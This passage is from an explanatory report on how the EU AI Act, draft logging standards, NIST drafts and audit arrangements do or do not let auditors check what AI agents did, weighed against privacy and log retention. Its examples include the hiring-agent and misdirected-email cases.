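A company also can't avoid the rules by having one agent read applications and another rank them, because the guidelines treat components that jointly influence a decision as one system, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Adding a human reviewer doesn't avoid the rules either, since the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out.

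The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting it and that even the final version won't be binding.

### What providers and deployers have to keep

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

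| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Enable the people overseeing it to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

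These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The July amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

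A system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the required logs. Its provider would have to judge whether switching to a new language model is a significant change.

Article 12 gives little detail about what the logs should contain. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* requires logs of events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale, and helping deployers monitor its operation. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people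 who verified the result.

For any other agent, a log could plausibly satisfy Article 12 without recording an email's recipient or the grant that authorised the email. An auditor couldn't use such a log to check whether the agent complied with policy P-7 from the March example. Zhao and colleagues also object that Article 12 doesn't specify who should write the records, so it doesn't require a second writer. Article 14 doesn't fill the gap, because it concerns what people understand, which a log of their clicks can't show.

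The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Suppose a hiring agent rejects an applicant in January, and the applicant learns in September that the agent mistook them for someone else. By then, the provider and the deployer may both have lawfully deleted their logs. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, points out that providers must keep a system's documentation for ten years, so an auditor could still read how the agent was supposed to work without being able to check what it did.

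Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, lets other laws, especially on data protection, change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. It also has financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires.

### Two unfinished logging standards

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical basis, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). Once the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers.

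Neither standard was finished when Zhao and colleagues checked in September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment on 28 May, and the comment period ended on 27 July, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). prEN 18229-1 is due to be published on 30 May 2027, and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June. If both keep to schedule, companies will have less than six months to apply them before the first duties begin.

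The public draft in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) says an entry can include a timestamp, its source, a code for the type of event, a severity level and the data itself. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, lists what that draft requires:

- error codes and messages, with their severity, impact and context
- what the system did about an error, including retries, fallbacks, notifications and escalations
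- times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers

This would help an engineer diagnose a fault, and it could record a retry after a blocked email if the system treated the block as an error. But an email can reach the wrong person without any error. The draft also treats users' requests and their outcomes as events to log, so that email might leave an entry, but none of the listed fields is specifically for the email's recipient, its approval or the policy in force. A company could include these details in the entry's data, but an auditor can't count on finding them.

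The draft's introduction argues that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. That is true of unexpected faults, but a company already knows its own rules on approvals and recipients. The draft also requires documentation that justifies the choice of logged events and specifies the log structure. An auditor could read this documentation before anything goes wrong and list the policies that would be undecidable from the logs.

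CEN's draft European *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A system can pass both checks and still violate a company's policy. For example, an agent meant to email customers can send a customer's data to the wrong address while running the right version for its intended purpose.

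Two details of this draft would still help an auditor. It counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, so a system could log that an approval never arrived instead of leaving a gap. It also requires that, if a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs be kept until somebody can identify and attribute the harm, which could take much longer than six months. However, the draft's definition of "integrity" could mislead because it includes completeness, which signatures and hash chains can't supply.

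### Documentation, test scores and trace formats

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two relevant drafts in the summer of 2026. One of them, NIST AI 300-1, from July, provides templates for documenting datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. According to Zhao and colleagues, it therefore has no defined field for an approval step or for the rules that decide whether an agent's action takes effect. Zhao has asked NIST to cover those rules.

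NIST AI 200-2, from August, is a framework for evaluating AI systems. Neither draft specifies a log of what an agent did, so an auditor couldn't use them to decide whether a particular email was allowed. The drafts are relevant to other claims, such as "the deployed agent is the one we documented" or "our evaluation shows that the agent is safe". To check the first claim, an auditor would also need run records that identify the model, the tool definitions and the controls in force.

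Zhao and colleagues use their own benchmark, CatchBench, to show how a test score can mislead. One part tests methods for spotting agents that have more permissions than their task needs, using 1,187 configurations from six sources. A set of five rules had an overall F1 score of 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging every configuration. The rules' scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on the source, and on two sources they did slightly worse than flagging everything. On another source, a rule that looked only at the order of the declarations scored a perfect 1.000 because of how that dataset was built. An auditor should therefore ask for results by source and compare them with those of a trivial method, such as flagging everything.

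The open-source project OpenTelemetry also gives engineers a common format for traces of running software. In its conventions for generative AI as of late 2025, the record of a tool call could name the tool and identify the call, but recording the arguments and results was optional because they might contain sensitive data. An auditor could check a rule about recipients only if the company had chosen to record the arguments, and would have needed other records for approvals and policy versions.

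The IETF's draft on agent identity also leaves the arguments out of its minimum record. Zhao and colleagues note that the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a security guide, recommends recording them. Companies have no legal duty to follow that guide.

### Who can demand the records

Public authorities have the strongest rights of access. The July amendment makes the EU's AI Office solely responsible for supervising many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, including agents that companies build on rented models.

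The AI Office may enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it, and it can appoint outside auditors. A company that refuses to cooperate faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for every day of delay.

The AI Office can also order a company to retain data, but this doesn't recover logs the company has already deleted. The office may use what it collects under these powers only to enforce the Act, so a customer in a dispute with a company over a misdirected email can't rely on the office to settle it with inspection records.

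The AI Office may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement, including business secrets. A company under investigation can see the evidence against it on negotiated terms that protect other companies' secrets.

### Audits of developers

In the United States, the new audit duties apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

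A federal arrangement should produce results sooner, but it is voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a White House accord. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

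These audits examine a developer's safety practices and might show whether the company tests its models properly or responds to reports of failures. They won't normally cover the grant log or mail gateway of a customer that runs an agent on one of those models, so they can't show whether a particular email was approved. The developer's agents may also be a small part of the problem if the fault lies in the customer's instructions or tools.

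Some evaluators now work inside AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, announced employee-like access for six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

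Even a narrow right to redact can remove a lot of evidence. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help others speed up their research too. METR could base its conclusions on this evidence, but readers have to trust METR's judgement. That may be acceptable for a general assessment of a developer, but in a dispute over one agent's action, the other side would want to see the records themselves or choose somebody to inspect them.

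### Full logs against privacy and deletion

The records that would settle such a dispute often contain private information about people who never dealt with the agent. If a log records every email in full and everything the model read, anyone who breaks into it gets the recipients and text of those emails and possibly whole customer files.

The ISO/IEC draft allows companies to limit what they log and how long they keep it, and to remove the link between the data and a person. According to VDE, third parties may access the logs only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store them securely and delete them when no longer needed. These measures reduce the privacy risk, but they can also prevent an auditor from determining whether a policy was followed. For example, if a company removes user identifiers, an auditor can't check whether the person who approved an email had the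 authority to approve it.

Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields the decision rule needs, which works well for a structural policy such as P-7. The company could store fingerprints of each email's recipient and file instead of the originals. But an ordinary fingerprint of an email address gives limited protection, because someone with a list of likely addresses can compute their fingerprints and look for a match. Computing the fingerprints with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays out of the log, though the auditor must still be able to use the key when needed.

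To check a semantic policy, the auditor still needs the text. Even if the company encrypts each message separately, as in the *Agent Flight Recorder* design, it is keeping private text in case somebody complains, and it has to justify how long it keeps it. Deleting the text sooner exposes fewer people if the log leaks, but gives those affected by a disclosure less time to discover it.

Companies also need to record their deletions. If a company notes which entries it deleted, when, and under which rule, an auditor can tell a log that expired on schedule from one that disappeared after a complaint.
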